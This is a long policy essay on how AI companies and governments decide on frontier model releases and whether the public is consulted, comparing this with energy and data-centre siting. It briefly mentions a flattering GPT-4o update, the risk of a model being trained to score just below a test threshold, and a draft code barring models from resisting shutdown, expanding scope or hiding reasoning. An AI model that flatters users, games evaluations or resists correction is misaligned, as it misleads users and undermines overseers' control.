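The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure mandatory. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", or once the company knows that it will. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A company can usually estimate this in advance, so the Commission may hear of a model before its training ends, far earlier than most reviewers. The company must also assess and reduce serious risks, keep technical documents that the authorities can request, and publish a summary of its training data.

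A company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice agrees to send the Commission a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally before the model goes on sale in the EU. The public gets a summary at most. Companies don't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine it for refusing.

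California's law gives the public more information and officials less. By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It must also regularly send a state agency summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which partly addresses the worry that the most dangerous models are ones the public hasn't seen. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws could be short-lived, since a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

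None of these laws requires a company to ask the public anything before it launches a model.

### Early but not open

GAO asked that open planning be both early and open, and the American reviews do much better at being early. Officials saw GPT-5.6 weeks before the launch, and their views changed who could use the model and when. These are major decisions for an AI release, comparable to choosing the site of a wind farm. But the reviewers usually get involved after the company has paid for the training, so they can delay or limit a model much more easily than they can question whether to build it.

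The reviews are almost entirely closed to the public, much like a utility's private talks with a regulator. Someone whose hospital or bank runs on software that a new model could attack has as much at stake as the companies on OpenAI's list, but has no way to question the people deciding. Nobody outside government and the developer can refuse a release the way the town council in Eurajoki could refuse a nuclear waste repository.

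The group that officials and companies consult is also unusual. Most of the named Glasswing partners are large American technology companies, and early access helps them protect their products before their competitors can. They may give excellent advice about security, but this advantage gives them a reason to favor the arrangement. Terwel's experiments suggest that people can also lose trust in a decision-maker who hears only one side.

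Selected partners can have influence that no one planned. Amazon had no formal say over Fable 5, but a report by its researchers prompted the model's withdrawal. This suggests that outside scrutiny can work without a veto, as long as someone with the power to act takes it seriously. A member of the public who found the same flaw would probably have had more trouble reaching the Commerce Department.

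### Secrecy and the right to choose

There are good reasons to keep part of this process secret. A description of how to get around a safeguard can help attackers until the company fixes the weakness, and Anthropic held back details of the flaws found by Mythos Preview until the software's owners had repaired them. If the NSA published its exact tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Companies would also be less willing to hand over models that lack safeguards if competitors might learn their trade secrets.

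Speed is another reason. Public hearings on power plants took months or years, and an AI model can become outdated in that time. OpenAI complained that even a short limited release kept useful tools from defenders. American companies also face increasingly capable open models from China.

These reasons justify keeping a test's contents secret, but they are much weaker reasons to hide which companies take part, what standard they must meet, which official made the decision or why a model had to come off the market. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, objects to the framework partly because the logic behind its results will stay hidden. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues from a different starting point that people should not have to accept powerful AI on "institutional faith" without evidence they can verify.

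Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a workable compromise. For every important decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary naming the person responsible and explaining why anything was left out. Officials could classify a record's contents but never its existence. This would take little time and give attackers little help. The public would also have learned who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn.

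Publishing more would not settle who should choose the partners. When Anthropic selected the Glasswing partners, a private company decided which organisations could use the best available tool to look for their own weaknesses and which had to wait. A government in Africa or South-East Asia could reasonably think that its own cybersecurity agency should come before an American bank. Anthropic's engineers may well know which software matters most, but expertise in AI gives the company no special right to decide who comes first. Anthropic seems partly to agree, since it suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector might eventually be best placed to do such work.

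An elected government has a better claim to decide, both in principle and in the eyes of voters, because citizens can vote it out. That claim is weaker when voters can't see what the government decided or why. Anthropic, which had just been forced to withdraw both models from its customers, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute would let Congress debate the criteria in public and let courts check how officials apply them. It would do less for the foreign users whom the June directive singled out, because they can't vote in the United States.

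## Public input to AI companies before release

AI companies have also consulted the public directly, including people outside the United States. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each run or paid for exercises in which ordinary people said how AI models should behave. None of the known exercises let the public influence whether, when or to whom a company would release a model.

### The experiments of 2023

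In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly by having a model check its own answers against written principles, which the company calls a constitution. Anthropic's staff had compiled the existing principles, and the experiment, known as Collective Constitutional AI, tested what would happen if the public supplied the principles instead.

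The participants roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They cast 38,252 votes online on statements about how an AI should behave and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers removed statements they judged irrelevant, hateful or technically infeasible, then kept those with broad support across groups of people who tended to vote differently. This excluded divisive ideas, such as putting the common good ahead of individual rights.

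About half of the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The researchers trained one model on each list. The public's model showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social characteristics, and the two did about equally well at language and mathematics. This is unusually direct evidence that public input can change a model, though comparing two models can't show which principles made the difference. The public's model was only for research, but in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its product, Claude.

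In May 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. Each winning team chose its own participants and method. OpenAI suggested questions such as how a chatbot should talk about public figures, and said at the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. The clearest result was a team that OpenAI set up in January 2024 to work on collecting public input.

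Meta held a "community forum" in October 2023 with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States and were recruited to resemble each country's population. They answered a survey, discussed balanced briefing material in small groups, questioned experts and answered the survey again. Most were willing to let chatbots remember past conversations or act like humans if users knew about it. Meta held another forum in 2024, on AI agents, with nearly 900 people from five other countries. It published the results of both, but there is no known list of proposals it adopted or rejected.

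### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI ran its own large exercise to gather public input on its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right answer, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. They did not comment on the Spec itself. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT‑5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec.

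People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. This figure probably counts pairs of responses, in which case random rankings would have agreed half the time, and 80 per cent is good but less impressive than it sounds. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec.

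The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they supported the final proposals.

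OpenAI's staff adopted some of the proposals, put off others and set some aside. One adopted proposal changed the Spec's wording on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). Two that they did not adopt would have allowed erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences, according to the website LLMBase.

OpenAI gave reasons, which many developers of power lines have not done. For example, it had to consider whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, while participants had judged individual responses and had no reason to think about what would happen if millions of people received them. This is a fair point, but it results from how OpenAI designed the study. Participants who had been told about the risk might have agreed with the company.

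The public also had the least influence over the rules with the most authority. Some parts of the Spec are defaults that users can change, such as the model's tone, while others bind everyone. OpenAI says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely the company is to adopt a public proposal to change it.

OpenAI published the study on 27 August 2025, less than three weeks after it removed GPT‑4o and then brought it back. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses, one of which came from GPT‑4o, but OpenAI did not ask them whether it should keep offering the model.

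| Exercise | Who took part | What they could influence | What changed | Reasons for rejecting ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, matched to the population | The principles for a research model | A less biased research model, and one principle for Claude | Too little support, or removal by the researchers |
| Democratic inputs, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Ways of consulting people | A new team at OpenAI | None needed, as nothing was binding |
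| Meta's first community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries, matched to the population | Advice on how chatbots should behave | No known list of changes | None known |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | The Model Spec | Some proposals adopted | Given for two areas |

OpenAI has continued this work on a modest scale. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, the company had already said it wanted "much more broad public input". It has also released CoVal, a dataset of the criteria that members of the public think a good answer should meet. But these criteria don't commit OpenAI to anything. The company says they represent the views of the people surveyed, not its own, and offers them as a tool for studying disagreement.

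### Behaviour, but not release

OpenAI's Model Spec is well suited to public input because anyone can read and criticise it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), many changes have followed public feedback. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

But OpenAI's leaders use the Preparedness Framework, not the Spec, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A member of the public can therefore tell OpenAI how a model should respond to a question about hacking, but has no similar way to say whether a model with critical hacking abilities should be released.

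How a chatbot behaves is still an important subject, because it affects everyone who uses one, and ordinary people know a lot about what makes an answer insulting or useless. A company could also reasonably argue that the public can't judge test results that the company has to keep secret. This argument is weaker for other parts of a release, because people don't need secret information to say how much notice they want before a model is withdrawn, or whether hospitals should get a new security tool before banks do.

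Public consultation also seems rare in AI projects generally. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collected 131 projects from around the world in which affected people could influence an AI system. Only 6 were mainly public consultations, and 3 were co-governance, in which outsiders share in running the system. Communities led 39, and 26 were joint design projects.

| Stage at which people took part | Projects out of 131 |
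|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

A project can appear in several rows. The public took part in deployment in a quarter of the projects, so involving them at that stage is possible. But the collection focuses on public, civic and humanitarian projects, and deploying a tool in one city is much simpler than releasing a frontier model worldwide.

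Mushkani warns that these numbers don't measure how common each kind of participation is. The searches were mainly in English and German and could find only projects documented online. The collection also leaves out projects in which participants had no documented way to influence decisions. This requirement excludes many ordinary consultations, which probably explains some of their apparent rarity. It can't explain why co-governance is so rare, since projects that share control would easily meet it.

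### A public vote on a tool for social workers

The closest thing to a public vote on releasing an AI tool took place outside the big AI companies. Nesta, a British research foundation, asked people about Magic Notes, which records social workers' meetings and drafts summaries for them to correct. A small company, Beam, makes the tool, but at the time it ran mostly on OpenAI's GPT‑4o.

Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports on 18 sessions with 137 people, of whom 101 broadly reflected the British public and 36 were receiving social care. Participants learned about AI in general, then about social care and an AI tool for social workers. They then discussed the tool's benefits and risks and voted on whether social workers should use it, and under what conditions.

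Most participants were in favour of the tool. In the general group, 83 per cent felt positive about it and 74 per cent thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Among people receiving care, 75 per cent felt positive. Participants also set conditions, such as consent from the person receiving care and regular checks that social workers were correcting the summaries. Some had doubts about using the tool in meetings with young people or victims of abuse.

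However, more than 100 councils were already trying out Magic Notes when the participants voted. Some asked why no one had consulted them sooner. In a separate poll by Nesta, 77 per cent of British adults had said it was important or essential to consult the public before introducing an AI tool in social care. The vote was also advisory, so a council could use the tool whatever the result.

Nesta says its process helps increase public trust and confidence in AI tools, but the published results from the sessions are only weak evidence for this. Participants were less worried about the risks of Magic Notes at the end than they were about the risks of AI in general at the start. But they might have worried less about a note-taking tool from the beginning, since a person checks everything it writes. The sessions also had no comparison group that learned about the tool without discussing it. Nesta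 wants its process to become the "gold standard", which gives it an interest in a good result.

The sessions are more convincing as evidence that ordinary people can give useful advice about AI in a short time. Participants had one tool, one use and a known group of affected people to consider. A frontier model has thousands of uses, so a company seeking similar advice might have to ask about a few important ones separately.

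### Accepting an unwelcome decision

People who like a tool easily accept the decision to introduce it. Legitimacy matters more to people who dislike the decision, and political scientists call their acceptance "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether losers' consent depends on how much people see of one another's reasons.

Researchers paid 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, considering race and gender in hiring, and strongly preferring domestic applicants to foreign ones. Some participants had first spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some saw a display that placed other participants on a scale from opposition to support, and could listen to recordings of them describing their experiences. The researchers assigned these two features separately,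 so some people had both and some had neither. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

People who saw the display reported more trust in the decision (by 0.71 standard deviations) and a better understanding of how it was made (0.77). They were also somewhat more willing to go along with it (0.34), though this result was less certain. The display did not measurably change their support for the policies. As in the siting experiments, a better process improved people's view of the decision more than their view of what was decided.

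These figures for the display apply to people who had not given an interview. Among those who had, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, an estimated 0.53 less. The interview by itself made people feel more heard but did not significantly raise their trust. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process may have reacted worse to losing. If so, a company that asks people for an hour of their time and then rejects their views may gain little trust from having asked.

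The researchers had fixed the results so that every participant would lose however they voted, and they chose which people appeared in the display to match. They had a good reason for this, since they wanted to study losers. A few participants had suspicions, and one who hadn't seen the display said "it's rigged". The experiment is still worrying, because it shows that an attractive presentation of other people's views can raise trust in a process without giving anyone influence over it.

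It is hard to say how far the results apply to AI companies. The participants were paid survey takers who had nothing to lose from the invented decisions and reported their trust immediately afterwards. They were also judging a vote among people like themselves, not a company with a product to sell.

### Criticisms and replies

An obvious objection to the companies' exercises is that a thousand people can't speak for everyone a model affects. OpenAI agrees that its sample was small compared with the world's population and that requiring English introduced bias. It calls the study an early experiment and hopes to include more people. A larger sample would be more precise, but it wouldn't bring in people who can't read English or don't join online panels. Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forum matched their participants to national populations more carefully, but the first covered only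 one country and the second only four.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Collective Constitutional AI left out statements that divided people, and OpenAI concentrated on preferences that many participants shared. This makes sense for a company that must choose one default for all its users, but it leaves the most contested questions, on which people may most want a say, to the company's staff. OpenAI partly addresses this by letting users change many of the defaults.

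A more basic objection is that none of this binds the company. In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Abiri (2024) considers Anthropic's written constitution a promising start because the public can read and debate its principles, but objects that a company that writes these principles itself is asking people to trust it with political choices that belong to the public. Abiri proposes that citizens of each jurisdiction draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that the law require or strongly encourage developers to train every frontier model used there on it.

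This would give the public real power over a model's principles, but it would be hard to carry out. A company that sells one model in 100 countries might have to train it on many conflicting constitutions. Abiri presents the idea as a thought experiment and assumes that training on a constitution works as developers claim. Even a binding constitution would mainly govern how models behave, so the company could still decide when to launch them.

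Some critics suspect that companies consult people mainly for publicity. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) call it "participation-washing" to invite people to take part without giving them real power or following up on what they say. They describe four levels of public involvement in AI and place company-led exercises on the second lowest, because the company owns the process and decides how much of the input to use. This complaint is much like the one about "alibi participation" in German siting research.

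OpenAI says its study was partly meant to make its decisions about model behaviour more legitimate. A company that wants legitimacy has a reason to consult people properly, so this aim doesn't prove bad faith. OpenAI also changed its Spec, explained some of its decisions not to make changes, and published the data so that others could check its conclusions. These are good signs, and Meta has done less to show what its forums changed. But OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and approved the changes, so outsiders can't tell what it would do if the public strongly opposed something it wanted.

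Timing is another weakness. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, complain that research on "democratic" AI looks almost exclusively at how companies develop models. In a democracy, they argue, consent is not a single event, and people must be able to withdraw it for as long as someone governs them. They propose a reporting system for AI similar to the one the US government uses for the side effects of vaccines. It would work like this:

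1. Anyone affected by an AI system can report a bad experience with it.
2. The organisation running the scheme combines the reports and looks for patterns, since one report alone may mean little.
3. If a pattern is serious enough, the organisation acts, for example by warning the public or restoring an earlier model.

Users' complaints about the flattering GPT‑4o update in April 2025 led to a public response from OpenAI, but only because they spread so widely on social media. Dai and colleagues contrast them with Reddit posts about people who developed "spiritual delusions" after using ChatGPT for a long time, which did not lead to a similar response. The delusions were probably harder to fix, but the researchers also suspect that separate personal stories were easier to treat as exceptions.

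A formal reporting system could include people who never use a model but are harmed by it. However, it couldn't replace consultation before a release, because people can only report harm after it has happened.

### AI agents that stand in for people

Consulting people takes time, and AI companies release new models every few months. Some researchers therefore want AI to do part of the work. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents.

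They give a reason that applies directly to releases. Some decisions depend on information a company can't share with the public, such as the details of a security weakness. An agent could in principle see this information and argue on a person's behalf without revealing it.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On the topic of privacy, for example, these included limits on government surveillance and ownership of personal data. Each person tried three methods, in random order and on different topics. When they compared the methods at the end, they gave these average ratings:

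| Method | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Joining the discussion themselves | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent to speak for them | 6.9 |
| Giving their views to a single AI, which wrote the policy | 6.1 |

People thought that sending an agent was about as fair as taking part themselves. The researchers report that, on a longer questionnaire, agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation. On the simple ratings in the table, agents closed 0.8 of the 1.5 points, or a little over half.

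The comparison is also biased in the agents' favor, because even the people who joined the discussion themselves talked with four AI agents, not other people. Participants were evenly split on how a discussion with agents would compare with one among humans, but none of them had tried both.

The study itself provides evidence for some of the objections to using such agents. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the result if they spoke later, were based on one of Anthropic's models, or had instructions to write longer messages or cooperate less. People who know how to instruct an agent, or can afford a better one, could therefore get more than their share of influence. Eighty per cent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

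Agents may also agree too easily. In an earlier test, 1,000 groups of agents representing invented people wrote rules for controlling large numbers of AI agents. Every group finished as early as it could because its members already agreed. People at a real public meeting on this subject would be unlikely to agree so readily, so a company that relied on this method could miss objections it needed to hear. The researchers switched to dividing a budget because that task forces the agents to disagree.

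Predicting people's views has similar problems. For their display, Fulay and colleagues had an AI model estimate each person's position from the interview, and its estimates were right 82 per cent of the time on average. That may be accurate enough to describe a group, but not to record each person's position, because a wrong estimate could list someone as supporting something they oppose.

People represented by an agent also miss some of the discussion's benefits. Participants changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them, and some complained that they had no control or that the agent gave in too easily. Anthis and colleagues accept much of this and recommend using agents to extend human participation, not replace it.

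If agents advised on a secret release decision, the company might supply the model behind them, the confidential information and the summary of their conclusions, and the people the agents represent could not check any of it. Those people would already have to trust the company, and Anthropic's own survey suggests that few Americans do.

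## Which siting findings carry over to AI releases

An AI company might look to siting research for help because utilities also faced a distrustful public. Some of the findings are about how people judge decisions in general, but others depend on features of power lines that a model release may not share.

### A power line and a model release

Researchers can survey people who live within 8 km of a wind turbine, but a general-purpose model has no local population to survey. This weakens the comparison between siting and AI releases, especially for consent, because it is unclear who would hold a veto. The difference matters less for consultation, since a long power line also crosses dozens of communities that want different things, and some AI decisions affect a group the company can easily identify, such as the people who used GPT-4o every day before OpenAI removed it.

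Siting disputes are a poor guide to how much conflict an AI company should expect, because a harmful release may provoke less protest than an ugly power line. People can see a power line from the kitchen window, but if a criminal uses a new model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients may never learn that AI was involved.

For trust, though, the comparison with siting may be stronger because AI's effects are invisible. Among neighbours of American wind farms, the link between a fair process and liking the project nearly halved once researchers accounted for how the turbines looked and sounded. People who can't observe a model's effects have little to judge except how the company behaves. Scheer and Sonnberger go further in *Addressing “the ones behind”*, arguing that people who accept or reject any technology are mainly judging those who make the decisions about it. They support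 this with examples from energy and don't test it, but it fits how people talk about AI companies.

Energy projects are harder to reverse than most AI releases, which weakens the comparison considerably. Utilities defended their plans largely because changing them was so expensive, whereas a company can quickly switch off most frontier models. It cannot withdraw a model whose weights are public, however, and switching a model off does not undo harm already done.

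Utilities also needed permits, so opponents could delay a project through hearings and the courts. An American AI company needs no permit to release a model, and the executive order of June 2026 did not change this, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. An AI company that decides in private therefore risks less than a utility did, which weakens the practical case for consulting people. The moral case is at least as strong, because people need informal consultation more when they have no formal way to object.

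Competition and secrecy make consultation harder to arrange for AI companies than for utilities. Most American utilities in the 1970s had a local monopoly, so a delay cost them money but did not send their customers to a rival. AI companies race one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, so a company that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. AI companies also have secrets that could help attackers. These differences make the comparison a weaker guide to what an AI company can do. They probably don't change how people judge a closed process, except that people may forgive secrecy if the company explains it well.

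The frequency of AI releases strengthens the comparison. A utility might choose a site for a large plant once in ten years, but Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. People can therefore soon find out whether an AI company kept its last promise. Swedish municipalities took years to see that the nuclear waste company would respect a refusal, whereas an AI company could earn or lose a similar reputation in months.

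Finally, people can avoid some uses of AI much more easily than others. Scheer and Sonnberger distinguish household technology, which people can stop using, from technology at work, which employees can't easily refuse, and external technology, such as a chemical plant, which its neighbours can't escape as individuals. The same AI model can be household technology as a chatbot on a phone, technology at work in a call centre, and external technology for a bank's customers if it can attack the bank's software. The comparison with a power line is weak for the phone, better for the call centre and strong for the bank.

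### The findings one by one

These differences affect the findings on conflict and consent much more than the findings on how people judge a process.

| Siting finding | What it depends on | Does AI meet the condition? | Will it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment makes developers defensive | A plan that is expensive to change | Yes for training a model, mostly no for the terms of its release | Conditional |
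| People who see a developer as open think the process fairer | People noticing how the developer behaves | Yes, though many already distrust AI companies | Likely |
| Influence over major aspects seems fairer than influence over minor ones | Major choices that are still open, and people who know it | Yes, if the company asks early enough | Likely |
| Late consultation backfires | People giving their time to a decision that is already closed | Sometimes, but more stays open after a launch | Conditional |
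| Volunteering and a right to refuse help to find a willing host | A community that can answer for itself, and alternatives if it says no | No for a general release | Unlikely |
| A fair process doesn't guarantee acceptance | People caring about the result as well as the process | Yes | Likely |

The finding about early commitment carries over only in part, because an AI company is tied to some of its decisions and free to change others. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with bills like these will find it very hard not to sell a model it has trained, but it can still easily change the terms. We should therefore expect AI companies to defend the decision to release a model and give way on the details. OpenAI's reversals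 in 2025 fit this, since they concerned an update, a menu and the rules of a video app. With GPT-6 Astra, the company delayed some training and the launch but did not abandon the model.

The finding about openness probably carries over to AI releases, because most of the wind farm neighbours who valued openness had never been to a meeting. They judged the developer from a distance, as nearly everyone must judge an AI company. But the finding is only a correlation. People who distrust an industry also tend to discount good news about it, so openness may improve a company's standing mainly with people who have no firm opinion yet.

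The finding about major and minor aspects comes from experiments on a university timetable, so it does not depend on having a site. It does require people to know which choices are open, which is not easy to ensure. In the related wind park experiment, most of the students misremembered who would take part in the decision.

Late consultation may do less harm in AI than in energy siting because a company can still change a product after launch. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users GPT-4o back after removing it, whereas a utility can change little once it has poured the foundations. A company can honestly consult people after a launch if it tells them what could still change. If it asks about something it has already decided, it will probably cause the same resentment that energy developers did, especially among people who gave their time to take part.

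The right to refuse carries over least well. It worked for nuclear waste partly because the people who agreed to host a site would live near it. Companies that volunteer for early access to a model, such as Anthropic's Glasswing partners, get most of the benefit, while much of the risk falls on people who never volunteered. Consent may therefore suit decisions about using a model better than decisions about releasing it. A council can still decline to give its social workers an AI tool, and a school can keep a chatbot out of its classrooms.

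Very likely, people can also think a release is fair and still dislike it. If someone fears losing her job to AI, a company's asking for her opinion first gives her no reason to fear it less.

### Thirty days before a release

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at hacking and plans to release it in 30 days. The 30 days are realistic because the June executive order gives the government up to that long to examine such a model. The rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

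| Decision | Major or minor | Who the company could consult | What it could ask them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model | Major | Government testers, outside evaluators, a small panel of citizens | What risk would be too high? |
| Who gets access first | Major | Hospitals, water companies, open-source maintainers, foreign cybersecurity agencies | Who is in most danger, and who has no security staff? |
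| Which safeguards to use | Major | Security and biosecurity specialists, people whose harmless work a safeguard might block | What should the model refuse, and how can users challenge a mistake? |
| When to withdraw an older model | Major | Its users, including businesses | How much notice do you need? |
| The model's tone | Minor | Trial users, mental health specialists | Is it helpful, or only pleasant? |
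| The interface | Minor | Users, including disabled people | What is confusing or impossible to use? |

Once a company has spent the money to train a model, decisions about access and safeguards are among the most important it has left, though they may look minor beside the decision to train it.

The developer should start by admitting which decisions it has already made. If it asks the public whether to release the model but would go ahead whatever they said, it is only pretending to give them a say, which did no better in the Dutch and British experiments than giving them none. It should ask this question only if a bad enough answer could delay the launch, and it should say in advance what answer would be bad enough.

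A consultation on access could go like this:

1. On day 1, the company publishes a draft rule, for example that it will favour organisations whose failure would harm the most people.
2. By day 10, a rural hospital replies that the rule passes over small organisations, which have the fewest security staff.
3. By day 20, the company sets aside some places for small hospitals and utilities.
4. On day 25, it publishes the final rule and its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

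The hospital doesn't need to learn how the model attacks software. It also gets an answer before launch, when the company can still change the list without taking away anyone's access.

The older model's retirement is the easiest subject for consultation, because it involves no dangerous secrets and the company knows who uses the model. But 30 days may be far too short for a business that has built its work around it. The company could launch the new model on day 30 and keep the old one until its users have had time to reply and prepare.

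Tone and interface can mostly wait for trials and feedback, since the company can adjust them after the launch. Tone still needs some care, because users in a small trial liked the GPT-4o update that turned out to flatter people. The table therefore suggests asking specialists as well.

Even if the process is well run, a month is little time for someone with a job and no lawyer. The citizens on Northern States Power's task force also wanted to start earlier and have more time.

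### Asking once about the standing rules

A company could avoid much of this rush by consulting people on rules that apply to all its releases. In the closest known example, reported by Rosenbacke and colleagues, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models on 14 September 2026 and gave the public six weeks to comment. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its scope without authorisation, adopt goals it was not given, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. These rules concern how models behave, but a company could consult the public in the same way on rules for access, safeguards and withdrawals.

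Consulting people once on the rules for releases would take much less time than consulting them on every release. If a company releases six models a year and consults for 30 days on each, it will spend 360 days on consultation over two years, and few people will keep replying. A single 12-week consultation on the rules would take 84 days and cover all 12 releases.

The company can also discuss rules before it trains the next model, which fits GAO's definition of "early" far better than a consultation in the last month before launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading when rapid price moves reach a level set in advance, so nobody has to choose that level in a panic. An AI company could likewise decide, months before it has a model to sell, which test results would delay a launch.

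Standing rules are dull, and as in German siting disputes, people may not ask for a say until a project feels real to them. A draft policy on levels of access might attract lawyers, competitors and campaigners, but hardly anyone else. People also can't foresee what the next model will do, so they may approve a rule in general and object when the company applies it.

Vague rules are another danger. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, but in January 2026 OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice. A rule requiring at least 90 days would have been harder to interpret so loosely.

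The best arrangement is probably a long consultation on the rules every year or two, with a short one before each release. In the short one, the company would explain how it had applied the rules and ask only about what was new. It would reopen the rules early if a model reached a new level of danger, as Astra did. Outsiders could then check each release against the company's promises, but only if the rules were public. The White House framework for testing models was still secret in September, according to CBS News.

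### Objections

A company may not know whom to consult, because its models have users in many countries and affect other people who never use them, and no electoral roll lists either group. But it doesn't need one list for every decision. In the 30-day example, each decision affects a different group, and the company already knows how to reach most of these groups. For choices that affect nearly everyone, it can recruit a sample that resembles the population, as Meta did in four countries. It could also give extra weight to people who can't avoid the model, since users who dislike it can leave. These methods are good enough for consultation but not for consent, because a sample has no authority to agree on everyone else's behalf.

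Delay is harder to deal with. If a company waits a month and its rivals don't, it may lose customers, and the public may be no safer because a rival has released an equally dangerous model. Companies already wait, however. OpenAI could have consulted other people with little added delay during the weeks when the government was examining GPT-5.6, or while the public was waiting for Astra. Consulting on standing rules need not hold up any release. But if people persuade a company to postpone a dangerous model, its rivals do gain an advantage. Only a rule that binds all the companies can remove that advantage, and no company can make such a rule alone.

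Security secrets limit what an AI company can tell people, but many useful answers don't depend on them. A water company can explain what would happen if its pumps failed without seeing a working attack. The secrets matter for judging whether the safeguards are strong enough, so the AI company could brief a small panel in confidence and let it publish a conclusion without the details. The panel should include critics as well as allies, since students in Terwel's experiments trusted a board more when it had heard both sides. The public would still have to trust the panel, but that is better than having to trust the company alone.

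Organised groups could also capture an open consultation, because people with strong views or paid staff are the most likely to reply. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, give some idea of how far this can distort the results. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S.*, reports that 90 per cent of public comments at hundreds of local government meetings opposed new data centres. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that in a representative survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, 49 per cent opposed new data centres in their area, 21 per cent supported them and 30 per cent were neutral. Among those who took a side, 70 per cent were opposed.

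People who spoke at meetings were more hostile than the general public, though probably partly because many of them faced a real project. A company can use open comments to find good arguments, whoever makes them, and survey a representative sample to learn how many people agree. It should treat comments from its own large customers as cautiously as those from campaigners, because both groups are well organised.

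### Data centres

Data centres are the part of AI to which the siting research applies directly, because they have neighbours, use local land and usually need local approval. Opposition to them grew quickly in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre, including 48 per cent who were strongly opposed. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) also found that views had worsened since January, although many people were unsure or knew little about data centres.

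Many of these projects began with a private decision that local officials helped to keep private. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which nondisclosure agreements hid the negotiations and the project surprised residents. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that residents may hear of a data centre only after officials have agreed to tax breaks for it. Developers want confidentiality while they compare sites, and to protect their designs, financing and possible tenants. Utilities once gave similar reasons. One consultant to developers told a conference that such a project is the "worst kept secret ever" because the workers tell the whole town.

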